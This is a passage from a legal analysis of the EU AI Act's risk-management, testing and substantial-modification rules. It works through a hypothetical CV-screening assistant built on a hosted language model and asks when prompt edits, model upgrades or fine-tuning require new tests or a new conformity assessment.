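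- (a) The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. For the CV assistant, one such risk is a lower score for applicants who took parental leave.
- (b) It estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the assistant to decide promotions.
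- (c) It evaluates other risks that emerge from post-market monitoring, the provider's collection and review of experience from a system in use.
- (d) It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified in step (a).

Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. A recession that leaves fewer vacancies harms applicants, but the vendor doesn't have to manage it. An unannounced change to the hosted model is a harder case because the vendor can't prevent it. But the vendor can test the model on a schedule and make its software stop when the supplier's response names an unfamiliar model, so this risk probably falls within the article.

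Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. For example, removing health information from CVs protects applicants' privacy but makes it harder to check whether the assistant marks down disabled people. The 2026 amendments ease this conflict by giving providers more freedom to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes.

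Paragraph 5 requires the residual risk, which remains after protective measures, to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It does not define "acceptable" or specify who decides, but it does put the measures in order. The provider first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the CV assistant, this could mean a prompt instructing the model to disregard career breaks, a rule that refers borderline applicants to a recruiter, and a warning against opening only the top ten files.

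Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system, both to find the most suitable risk-management measures and to ensure that it performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Trials in real-world conditions are optional. Testing takes place during development, as appropriate, and in any event before the provider markets the system or puts it into service. The provider must measure the results against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

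The vendor's 2% limit on name-pair failures could be such a threshold, since the vendor fixed it before the test. But Article 9 doesn't specify a numerical threshold, sample size or confidence level. With 6 failures in 500 pairs, the measured rate is 1.2%, which is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.4%. The vendor would pass if the limit applies to the measured rate and fail if it applies to the upper bound, so it should state in advance which one it means.

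A non-inferiority margin can't replace this limit, because the margin only compares a new version with an old one, while paragraph 5 concerns the total risk that remains.

Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use the assistant to select apprentices. Paragraph 10 lets a provider combine its Article 9 duties with risk management that other EU laws already require.

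### A lifelong process with tests before launch

The risk management process in paragraph 2 must run throughout the system's lifecycle, but paragraph 8 requires testing only before the system is marketed or put into service. The legal scholar Schuett noted this difference in an early analysis of the Commission's 2021 draft and concluded that providers may decide when and how often to test, as long as they test before that point. Schuett considered two rounds of the whole risk management process the minimum, one during development and one before deployment. A single round would not fit the requirement to run the process throughout the lifecycle.

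The final text keeps the difference. The testing rules moved down one paragraph, and "preliminarily defined metrics" became "prior defined metrics", but the timing of the tests stayed essentially the same. The legislators also accepted a proposal from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, that providers plan the process as well as run it.

Two rounds are too few for a product that stays on the market. Both take place before deployment, when there is no real use to evaluate, so a provider that stopped there would never carry out step (c). Schuett did expect providers to evaluate what their monitoring found, so the figure makes sense only as a minimum before launch.

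The wording of step (d) also suggests that the process repeats. It requires measures only against risks identified in step (a), not those found through monitoring in step (c). If the process ran only once, a provider would have to evaluate a newly discovered risk but not address it. If the process repeats, that risk is already known in the next round, and the provider has to address it.

This settles that risk management continues after release, but not that testing does.

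### The case for a duty to test again

The purposes of testing in paragraph 6 still apply after launch. If monitoring reveals a new risk in the second year, the provider needs a suitable measure against it, and under paragraph 6 testing is the way to find one. A test of the launch version also can't ensure that a later configuration performs consistently. On this view, the deadline in paragraph 8 is a minimum and does not rule out later tests. A vendor that keeps writing new versions is also arguably still developing the product.

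The first paragraph of Article 15, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the lifecycle, which includes the period after launch. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Suppose the vendor declares that the assistant agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of CVs, then rewrites the prompt. It can't know whether the instructions are still correct without measuring accuracy again.

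*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the Act still does not specify robustness in enough detail. The objection is fair, and this lack of detail would make it hard to prove a breach from one slightly lower score. But the objection concerns the level of performance that Article 15 requires, not how long the provider has to maintain it.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, documented as policies, procedures and instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, point (a) requires the system to include procedures for managing modifications. Point (d) requires procedures for examination, testing and validation "before, during and after the development" of the AI system, along with their frequency. Of all these provisions, point (d) refers most directly to later testing. The requirement to state a frequency suggests tests that the provider repeats, although "after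 the development" could also mean a final check before launch.

The European Commission's *Article 72* page sets out the duty of post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This seems to include cases where applicants write their CVs with chatbots. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives timely corrective action as one purpose of monitoring, and says monitoring is important for systems that continue to learn after release. The duty covers all high-risk systems, including those whose weights never change.

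Monitoring often can't establish compliance without a test. Suppose the assistant invites 24% of women in March and 20% in April, after a change to the prompt. The new prompt may have caused the drop, or employers may have advertised different jobs in April. The vendor can tell these explanations apart by running the name pairs and the career-break cases on both versions of the prompt.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to act immediately if it considers, or has reason to consider, that a system does not comply with the Act. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform deployers. This duty could arise before the provider has reached any conclusion, for example if complaints from several employers give it reason to suspect a fault. A correction is also a change to the system, and the provider needs some evidence that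 it worked.

*Recital 65* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also supports continued review. It states that the aim of regular review is to ensure the risk management system's "continuing effectiveness", and that providers should justify and document significant decisions. It also mentions risks from the interaction between a system and its environment, so a provider may have to reconsider those risks when the environment changes, even if the system does not.

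### The case against a test for every edit

The strongest argument against a general duty to re-test is a difference in wording that Schuett noticed. The legislators wrote "entire lifecycle" in the paragraph on risk management and "development process" in the paragraph on testing. Courts usually assume that such a difference within one article is deliberate. The Act also defines placing on the market as the first time a system becomes available in the EU, so an ordinary update does not obviously restart the timetable in Article 9(8). A larger change may restart it, depending on the separate rules on substantial modification.

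The other provisions are flexible about method. Article 17 requires the provider to state how often it tests, but sets no frequency. Article 72 requires monitoring proportionate to the technology and its risks, but this covers collecting data, not running tests. Article 17 also asks for procedures proportionate to the provider's size, and since the 2026 amendments it has expressly included small mid-cap companies alongside smaller firms and start-ups. Even a small provider must maintain the rigour and protection needed for compliance.

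Requiring a full test for every edit would also cause problems. Employers who use the CV assistant may correct spelling mistakes in their hiring guidelines every week, and each correction would trigger a full test. If a high-risk system needed an emergency prompt change like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o, having to finish a three-hour test suite first would conflict with the duty to take corrective action immediately.

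### Assessing every change and testing where necessary

The best reading lies between these positions. The provider has to consider how each change could affect the risks it has identified, though it can assess routine edits as a group. It has to test whenever it can't otherwise tell whether the system still meets the requirements. In conventional software, an engineer can sometimes tell from the code that an edit affects only the colour of a button, but reading a new sentence in a language model's prompt rarely reveals all its effects. The provider of a system built on a language model will therefore need to test more often.

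Past incidents strengthen the duty. Schuett proposed counting a risk as known if the provider could have discovered it with reasonable effort, for example from an incident database or prominent news reports. The harmful effects of prompt changes at xAI and Anthropic received wide coverage, so by this standard the vendor could not plausibly argue that it had no reason to expect trouble from a small edit.

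*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that tests this reading. A credit-advice chatbot passes its assessment before launch. Three weeks later its provider rebuilds the index of documents from which the chatbot retrieves information, and the rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. The paper argues that the rebuild is not a substantial modification, because the model's weights are unchanged, and so nothing triggers a new assessment.

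Even if they are right about the conformity assessment, Article 9 still applies, because it requires risk management throughout the system's life, whether or not the system is substantially modified. A provider that sees the rate more than double has to evaluate the risk and may have to correct the system. Article 9's main weakness is that it lists no events that require a test and sets no deadline, so a provider with poor monitoring could miss the increase for months.

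Paul and Nandy propose software that fills this gap. It watches for five kinds of change: shifts in the system's outputs, new capabilities, and changes to the retrieved documents, the prompt, or the add-ons that adapt the model. Changes in the lowest of three tiers trigger automated robustness tests within four hours. Those in the middle tier also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours, and a new capability triggers a full reassessment. In trials on two company systems, the software found everything that a manual audit had found, with about 75% less labour. The trials show that a provider can automate much of an expert's checklist, but they don't show that a court would accept the result as compliance. Paul and Nandy chose the time limits themselves. A provider should run the tests on its own changes before release, rather than within four hours afterwards.

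### How much care is enough

A provider that tests after a change still has to decide how thorough to be and when the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (2023) that this was unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution.

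They drew on experience with medical devices, where the Commission had interpreted the same phrase as ruling out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. The rule also encouraged companies to hide how they made their decisions, with some consultants advising clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document.

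Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness based on four factors: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precaution costs, and how far it reduces the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour, for example, would prevent many road deaths but make cars nearly useless. They did not want costs and risks to count equally, so they suggested the standard known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which generally allows a precaution to be left out only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They also wanted regulators and affected groups to take part in these judgements, since commercial providers have an interest in keeping their own costs low.

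The final text includes some of the changes they discussed. It refers to "reasonably foreseeable" risks, calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures, and requires risks to be reduced through design "in as far as technically feasible". But the legislators rejected the European Parliament's proposal that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Parliament's reference to consulting experts and outside stakeholders is also missing from Article 9, although a similar phrase appears in Recital 65.

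Teichmann (2026) interprets the final text as an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard that becomes stricter as technology improves. The provider has to keep up with the state of the art, so a risk that nobody can reduce today may become unacceptable once a remedy exists. As regression suites become cheaper and more common, a provider will therefore find it harder to justify not having one. Teichmann also suggests that a CV-screening tool might need less intensive human oversight than a system that prioritises emergency patients, perhaps only periodic audits and a way to override its decisions. But Teichmann would probably treat systematic discrimination as an unacceptable risk, and with only periodic audits, a change that makes the tool discriminate could stay in use for months.

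An economic reading of Article 9, also from 2026, sets a lower standard. The provider takes another precaution only while the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost. It then weighs the remaining risk against the system's usefulness to society, so a more useful system may carry slightly more risk. This second step is controversial because the Act's rules for high-risk systems give little weight to benefits. Under this reading, nobody can reliably price every harm to fundamental rights, so the method combines several measurements, chosen in advance, with a written explanation of the trade-offs. Choosing the measurements in advance should discourage "metrics shopping", in which a provider looks for the measure that makes its product look best.

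The two standards also differ on how hard a provider must look for unknown risks. Schuett's rule of thumb was that effort should increase with the potential harm. On the economic reading, a search is reasonable only if it is likely to find enough to justify its cost, however serious the potential harm. A provider could use that argument to skip an expensive search for rare but severe discrimination.

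ALARP fits the wording of Article 9 better than the economic reading does. "Technically feasible" describes what engineers can do, not what is profitable, and the phrase would have little effect if the test were a simple comparison of costs and benefits. On the economic reading, the phrase only expresses a preference for safety by design. Words such as "reasonably" and "appropriate" elsewhere in the article show that cost also matters, and ALARP gives effect to both kinds of wording.

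A separate proposal in the economic reading is that courts should review a provider's risk management under Article 9 as they review managers' decisions under the business judgement rule. Company law in many countries uses this rule to protect managers from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an accident was after it has happened. Under the rule, courts ask whether managers acted in good faith and on sufficient information, not whether the decision turned out well.

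The proposal acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. The rule was developed for managers who take risks with their own company, whereas Article 9 protects other people, such as job applicants who never agreed to the risk. Nothing in Article 9 limits a court's review in this way. The rule would also make it easier for a provider to defend a well-documented but inadequate test. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code is an example, though it falls outside Article 9. The company tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regression, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. A court that reviewed only whether the decision was informed and made in good faith might accept it. Under ALARP, the court would also ask why the company had not run the broader evaluations first, if they were affordable.

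### One new line in the CV assistant's prompt

Suppose the vendor adds "Keep the reasons under 40 words" to the system prompt. The instruction does not mention scores, but with less room for reasons, the model may consider fewer of an applicant's qualifications. This could affect people with unusual careers more than others.

The vendor can estimate whether a test is worthwhile. Suppose that running the bias tests costs €170, including staff time, and that one in 100 edits like this raises the rate of unfair scores by a percentage point. Among 50,000 applicants, such an edit would affect 500 people. If the tests catch half of the bad edits, each run spares an average of 2.5 people:

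1/100 × 500 × 1/2 = 2.5

The tests' benefit at least equals their cost if sparing one applicant an unfair score is worth €68 or more. If a cost were "grossly disproportionate" only when it exceeded three times the benefit (the Act gives no figure), ALARP would require the tests at a value of about €23 or more. An unfair score can keep someone from getting a job interview, so the vendor should run the tests under either standard.

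The two standards differ on expensive precautions. Suppose an outside audit costs €20,000 and would catch the other half of the bad edits. The economic reading would require the audit only if sparing one applicant were worth at least €8,000, while ALARP would require it if sparing one were worth at least about €2,700. A vendor would reasonably reserve such an audit for a new model or a new way of scoring, where the chance of harm is much higher than one in 100.

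The readings lead to these duties for the new line:

| Reading | What the vendor does before release |
|---|---|
| Article 9(8) alone | No new test, if it tested the assistant before launch |
| The lifelong duties together | Assesses the edit, records the decision, and runs the bias tests unless it can rule out an effect on scores |
| A test for every edit | Runs the full suite |
| ALARP | Runs the bias tests unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk |
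| Costs against benefits | Runs the bias tests if the expected benefit exceeds the cost |
| Business judgement | Decides in good faith on sufficient information and keeps a record |

The vendor can release the line without any inquiry only under the first reading, which leaves out the duties in Articles 15, 17 and 72. Even under the lenient business judgement approach, a vendor that had neither tested the line nor considered its effects would struggle to show that its decision was informed.

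The vendor can decide most cases in advance by stating in its procedure for modifications which tests each kind of change requires. For the new line, the vendor would record the exact text, the reason for the change, the test results, the limit they had to meet and the name of the person who approved it. If testing revealed a problem, the vendor would revise or abandon the line. A spelling correction might need only an automated run of the small suite. The vendor should hesitate to exempt any edit from testing entirely, since even a mostly clarifying revision did harm in the study by Muse and colleagues.

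### When the supplier makes the change

The vendor also has to plan for changes it does not make. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine a system much like the CV assistant, which uses another company's language model to read applications and rank candidates. Working with staff at an Italian bank, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation rules into 94 requirements and 488 questions for developers.

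One question is whether the provider has identified events in outside systems that could cause errors. Punzi and colleagues explain that an update to the supplier's model could make scores unfair or inconsistent. They suggest version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual outputs as evidence of preparation. They also suggest reports from regression tests run after model changes, but only for open models. That restriction is too narrow, because the test requires only the model's answers and a vendor can therefore run its 500 name pairs through a closed model as well.

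A vendor that builds on a closed model does lack information about causes. The supplier has to give companies that build on its model only part of the documentation it must prepare for the authorities, and the vendor may not get details of the training process or the reasons for design choices. Even so, Punzi and colleagues place final responsibility for compliance on the provider of the high-risk system.

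Under the Act, the two companies are meant to close part of this gap through a written agreement covering the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. The vendor should ask for advance notice of changes to both the model and the serving software, and for continued access to the old version while it tests the new one. If a small vendor lacks the bargaining power to get these terms, it needs to schedule tests more often and have a fallback model, or choose another supplier.

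### Dates, penalties and guidance

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. Systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, must now comply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028.

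The vendor of the CV assistant therefore has until December 2027. Waiting that long would be unwise, because the supplier may retire the current model before the vendor has recorded a baseline.

Paul and Nandy report that breaches of the high-risk obligations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The draft that Schuett analysed set the maximum at €20 million or 4%. Schuett expected actual fines to be well below the maximum, as they have been under EU data protection law. Schuett also expected authorities to begin by asking a provider to demonstrate compliance. A vendor with dated test results and records of its decisions could answer such a request much more easily than one that had to rerun old versions.

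An employer might also sue the vendor for breach of contract. It is less clear whether a rejected applicant could rely on Article 9 to claim damages. In some member states, that may depend on whether the article protects individuals or only imposes organisational duties, a question Schuett left open.

The Commission has not yet issued some of the guidance that providers need. Under the amended Article 72, it must adopt guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III rules apply. It also plans guidelines on which parts of the quality management system smaller companies may simplify. Its published draft guidelines on high-risk systems help a company determine whether Article 9 applies to it, but do not help it decide how often to test.

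Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers some help in its *Quality management system guideline*, which has separate sections on managing changes and on testing and validation. European standards bodies have also drafted a standard for quality management. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS says the draft translates Article 17 into controls that companies can implement and audit. Once the standards bodies have adopted the standard and the EU's Official Journal has cited it, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The vendor would still have to choose its own limit for unfair scores and defend that choice.

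## Which changes require a new conformity assessment

Article 9 requires the vendor of the CV-screening assistant to manage risks as long as the product is in use. A separate rule determines when the vendor must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure used before a high-risk system goes on sale to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

The vendor carries out this assessment itself. Among the high-risk uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to a recital of the 2026 amending regulation. The vendor checks its quality management, technical documentation and design against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. It also decides whether an update needs a new assessment, although the authorities can disagree later.

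### Substantial modification

Article 43(4) requires the provider to get a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only current customers will use the modified system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition in Article 3(23). A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose. The 2026 amendments did not change either provision.

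The definition covers changes to the system, not only to the model. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Paul and Nandy were therefore wrong to rule out a substantial modification in their credit-advice example merely because the model's weights had stayed the same. The rise in made-up answers is relevant to the Act's accuracy requirement, so rebuilding the document index may well count as a substantial modification unless the provider had planned for it.

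### When a change affects compliance

The Act does not explain when compliance "is affected". On a narrow reading, a change affects compliance only if the system then fails a requirement. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) leans towards this reading. It is an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. The narrow reading leaves the new assessment with little purpose, because a system that fails a requirement cannot pass the assessment, and the provider would have to correct it anyway.

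The article itself requires a change to have an actual effect on compliance. Recitals create no duties, but Recital 128 suggests a much wider reading because it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, as almost any edit to a language model's prompt may.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) takes a middle position. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. The paper argues that a change can affect compliance by altering how well the system meets the requirements, and therefore the risk. This follows the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, under which a modified product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and the hazard is different or the risk is higher. The middle reading fits the Act best, because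 it requires a new assessment when the existing evidence no longer shows that the system complies.

It still leaves open how large the increase in risk must be. CERRE wants the Commission's AI Office to publish criteria, numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and do not count. European guidance on medical software already includes worked examples and a flowchart. CERRE also argues that the rule should generally exclude routine updates, because providers would otherwise hesitate to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the series, and companies like these would benefit from a lenient rule. CERRE's concern is still reasonable, since a vendor might delay a security fix that required a new assessment.

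According to the *Blue Guide*, a manufacturer doing a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This helps less with a language model, because it is harder to show that a modification doesn't affect a given aspect.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) has a specific rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not require a new assessment if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

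The CV assistant does not learn by itself, because the vendor installs each update. The vendor therefore has to rely on the general definition, which excludes every change that it foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, supports this reading. Point 2(f) requires, where applicable, a detailed description of predetermined changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, and it isn't limited to systems that learn. An authority could object that Article 43(4) would not need its special rule for learning systems if planning exempted every kind of change. The likely answer is that the rule removes doubt about those systems, where nobody decides on each change.

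The plan has to be specific, because Recital 128 requires the vendor to both foresee a change and assess it. A vendor that writes "we may replace the model at any time" has foreseen the replacement but not assessed it. CERRE adds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A vendor therefore has to choose between a broad assessment, which takes more work before launch, and a narrow one, which it may have to repeat often.

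Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that a provider can reliably plan changes to a model, because it would have to calculate how far a given amount of fine-tuning can alter the model's behaviour. They know of no technique for this and do not expect one soon, since nobody can generally predict what a neural network will learn from data it hasn't yet seen. This is a strong objection to a plan in which the provider promises how the next model will behave. It is much weaker against a plan to release only models that pass a set of tests, because the provider then doesn't need to predict the result of training, though the protection depends on how good the tests are.

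For the CV assistant, the description under Annex IV might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the CV assistant |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A newer model from the same supplier; new wording in the prompt that leaves the scoring criteria alone |
| Excluded changes | New scoring criteria; new kinds of input, such as video; any use except ranking job applicants |
| Tests | 1,000 name pairs, career-break cases, comparison with recruiters' decisions, a new search for attacks |
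| Limits | 95% upper bound on name-pair failures below 2%; no test more than one point worse than in the assessed version |
| Decision | Approval by someone outside the development team; no release under the plan after a failed test |
| Rollback | Conditions for restoring the last accepted configuration and rescoring the affected applicants |

The launch version must meet the same limits, but the original test of 500 pairs was too small to show that it does. With 12 failures in 1,000 pairs, the measured failure rate is still 1.2%, but its upper bound falls from about 2.4% to about 1.9%.

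The plan compares each update with the assessed version because the legal definition refers back to the initial assessment. If each update were compared only with the previous version, many small updates could add up to a system that was never assessed. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of accumulated changes, but notes the extra burden. Comparing every release with the assessed version, as the plan does, would provide much of the same protection.

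Under the amended Article 11, smaller companies may now submit their technical documentation in a simplified form. A small vendor should still describe its planned changes in full, because the exemption from a new conformity assessment depends on that description.

### The American plan for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts plans of this kind for medical devices, under a power that Congress gave it in 2022. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its device application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new application for each one.

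In its guidance on AI software, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the acceptance criteria and the update procedure. The table above has most of these elements, but the vendor would also have to explain why the benefits of each permitted change outweigh its risks.

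The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer uses it, whereas the CV vendor assesses its own. The vendor can start sooner, but an authority may decide two years later that the plan was too vague to exempt any change from a new conformity assessment.

Even a good change control plan can fail to cover effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that raises alarms on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a change control plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The recalibration is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two systems were designed to use the old scores, so the ward alarm may now work less well even though it hasn't changed. The CV vendor should ask employers which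 other software uses its scores, and warn them before those scores change.

### Measuring how far a model has changed

A provider might hope to decide whether a change requires a new conformity assessment by measuring how much its model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues developed such measures for the related problem of determining when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new model, with its own duties for whoever modified it.

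They first propose comparing capability profiles, which rate a model's ability in four cognitive domains. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences in each domain. If a model moves from (4, 3, 5, 2) to (4.5, 3, 4.7, 2), the distance is 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8. Over successive changes, these distances add up to the distance between the first and last profiles if each ability keeps moving in the same direction.

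The alternative is to compare the two models' answers to individual questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models with that accuracy would agree about 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). If the two versions actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is about 0.71, where 1 means identical choices and 0 means the agreement expected from independent models.

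The two measures can give opposite results, because a model can keep the same abilities while changing many individual answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for general-purpose models, which have to handle many tasks. The CV vendor would learn more from individual answers, because its product does one task and an unchanged average could hide applicants who have moved from "invite" to "decline". Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that capability profiles also miss changes in what a model tends to do with its abilities.

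Testing every altered model is expensive, so the study also considers predicting changes in behaviour from proxies, such as the alteration's cost, the computing power used, and the amount and variety of data. Researchers would first have to establish how well each proxy works. For quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, they could compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and compare their profiles with those of the originals. A proxy that works for one method may not work for another, and removing a skill takes much less effort than adding one.

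The Commission already uses computing power as a proxy when general-purpose models are modified. Under its guidelines, someone who modifies a model is presumed to become its provider if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power of the original training (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025, *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*). Suppose the CV vendor fine-tunes an open model on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, and computing power is proportional to tokens, the vendor has used about 1/300,000 of the original computing power.

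The vendor therefore almost certainly does not become the provider of a new model, but it may still have substantially modified its hiring system. Endal and colleagues, a group of compliance professionals, object that modifications that take little compute can change a model's risks considerably. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave their own thresholds for policymakers to set. They also do not count new prompts or tools as changes to a model, though either could substantially modify a system built on it.

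### When an employer or integrator becomes the provider

Someone other than the original provider may make the change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways in which a deployer or another third party can take on a provider's obligations under Article 25(1):

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
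- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a licensed general chatbot falls under the third item. It is less clear whether the item covers a company that gives the chatbot to all its staff, some of whom are recruiters who use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems.

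The original provider's description of the system also matters, because the Act defines the intended purpose by the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, banning high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the advertising promotes those uses.

A company can be the provider of an AI system even if it does not alter the underlying model. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company that serves banks and insurers by adding prompts and retrieved documents to other companies' models. Unique AI considers itself a distributor for most of its clients, partly because it does not alter the language model and excludes high-risk uses. The CV vendor could not make the same argument, because it sells a high-risk system under its own name.

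An employer can become the provider of the CV assistant without realising it. In one of CERRE's scenarios, a human resources department uses the vendor's interface to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. If the vendor tested cut-offs between 50 and 80 and the interface accepts only those, the employer has made a change that the vendor planned. If the employer can enter any number or rewrite the prompt, it may make a substantial modification. The vendor should therefore limit the settings to the range it has tested.

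When another company becomes the provider, the original one stops being the provider of that specific system but has to help its successor. The amended Article 25 on EUR-Lex requires it to share technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and to give technical access for testing. It can now be fined for failing to help. CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifying company to tell the original provider, so the original provider should require notice in its contracts.

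### Systems on the market before December 2027

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems marketed before the high-risk rules take effect only if their design changes significantly from that date. For the CV assistant, the date is 2 December 2027, though the Commission's draft guidelines still give August 2026 for this provision. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

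The exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. According to the recital that explains the amendment, the vendor can keep selling the system to new employers as long as its design stays unchanged. After a significant change, the system must meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment. A redesign in November 2027 would not end the exemption, but the same redesign a month later would.

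The Act's articles do not define a significant change in design, but Recital 177 treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Replacing the language model therefore probably qualifies, because the model produces the scores. If so, a product built on a hosted model will not stay exempt for long. The model's supplier may retire it on 60 days' notice, and the vendor would have to test a replacement and comply with the whole set of rules in that time. An exempt system may also have had no initial conformity assessment, in which case the vendor can't argue that it planned the change in that assessment. A vendor that expects to change models in 2028 would do better to complete an assessment in 2027 that includes a plan for changes.

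### Five changes to the CV assistant

Suppose the vendor has completed its assessment and then considers five changes. No court has interpreted the definition, so the answers below are only the most likely ones.

| Change | New assessment? | What could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typing correction in the prompt | Almost certainly not | The correction changes a number or a criterion |
| New scoring instruction | Uncertain | The effect on accuracy and fairness |
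| Upgrade of the supplier's model | Probably | A plan in the first assessment that covers the upgrade |
| Fine-tuning on new data | Probably, the first time | A plan for later rounds with the same kind of data |
| Use for promotions | Yes | A first assessment that already included promotions |

Correcting "aplicant" to "applicant" is maintenance. The vendor should still run its small test suite and keep the result to show that it considered the risk. Changing the required experience from "5 years" to "3 years" creates a new criterion, even if the original number was a typing error.

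Suppose the vendor adds the scoring instruction "Award up to ten points for management experience". The system's purpose is still to rank job applicants, so whether it needs a new conformity assessment depends on whether the change affects compliance. The new scores may agree better with recruiters' judgements but disadvantage applicants who took parental leave and had less time to become managers. If failures on the career-break test rise from 1% to 6%, the risk has clearly increased, and the vendor should drop the instruction instead of assessing the system again. If they rise to 1.5%, neither the Act nor the existing guidance makes clear whether a new assessment is required.

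CERRE gives the example of a vendor that moves its hiring tool to a newer general-purpose model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. Without a plan, the vendor should assume that it needs a new assessment, even if accuracy has improved, because the old results are for a different model. The vendor has a good argument for the exemption if it had the plan in the table above and the updated tool passes every test.

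An unannounced change by the model supplier is harder to classify. Article 25(1) covers any "third party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system, which, read literally, could make the supplier the provider of a hiring tool it has never seen. A court would more likely hold the vendor responsible, since the vendor sells the system and chose a model that could change. The vendor can avoid most of this problem by pinning the model version.

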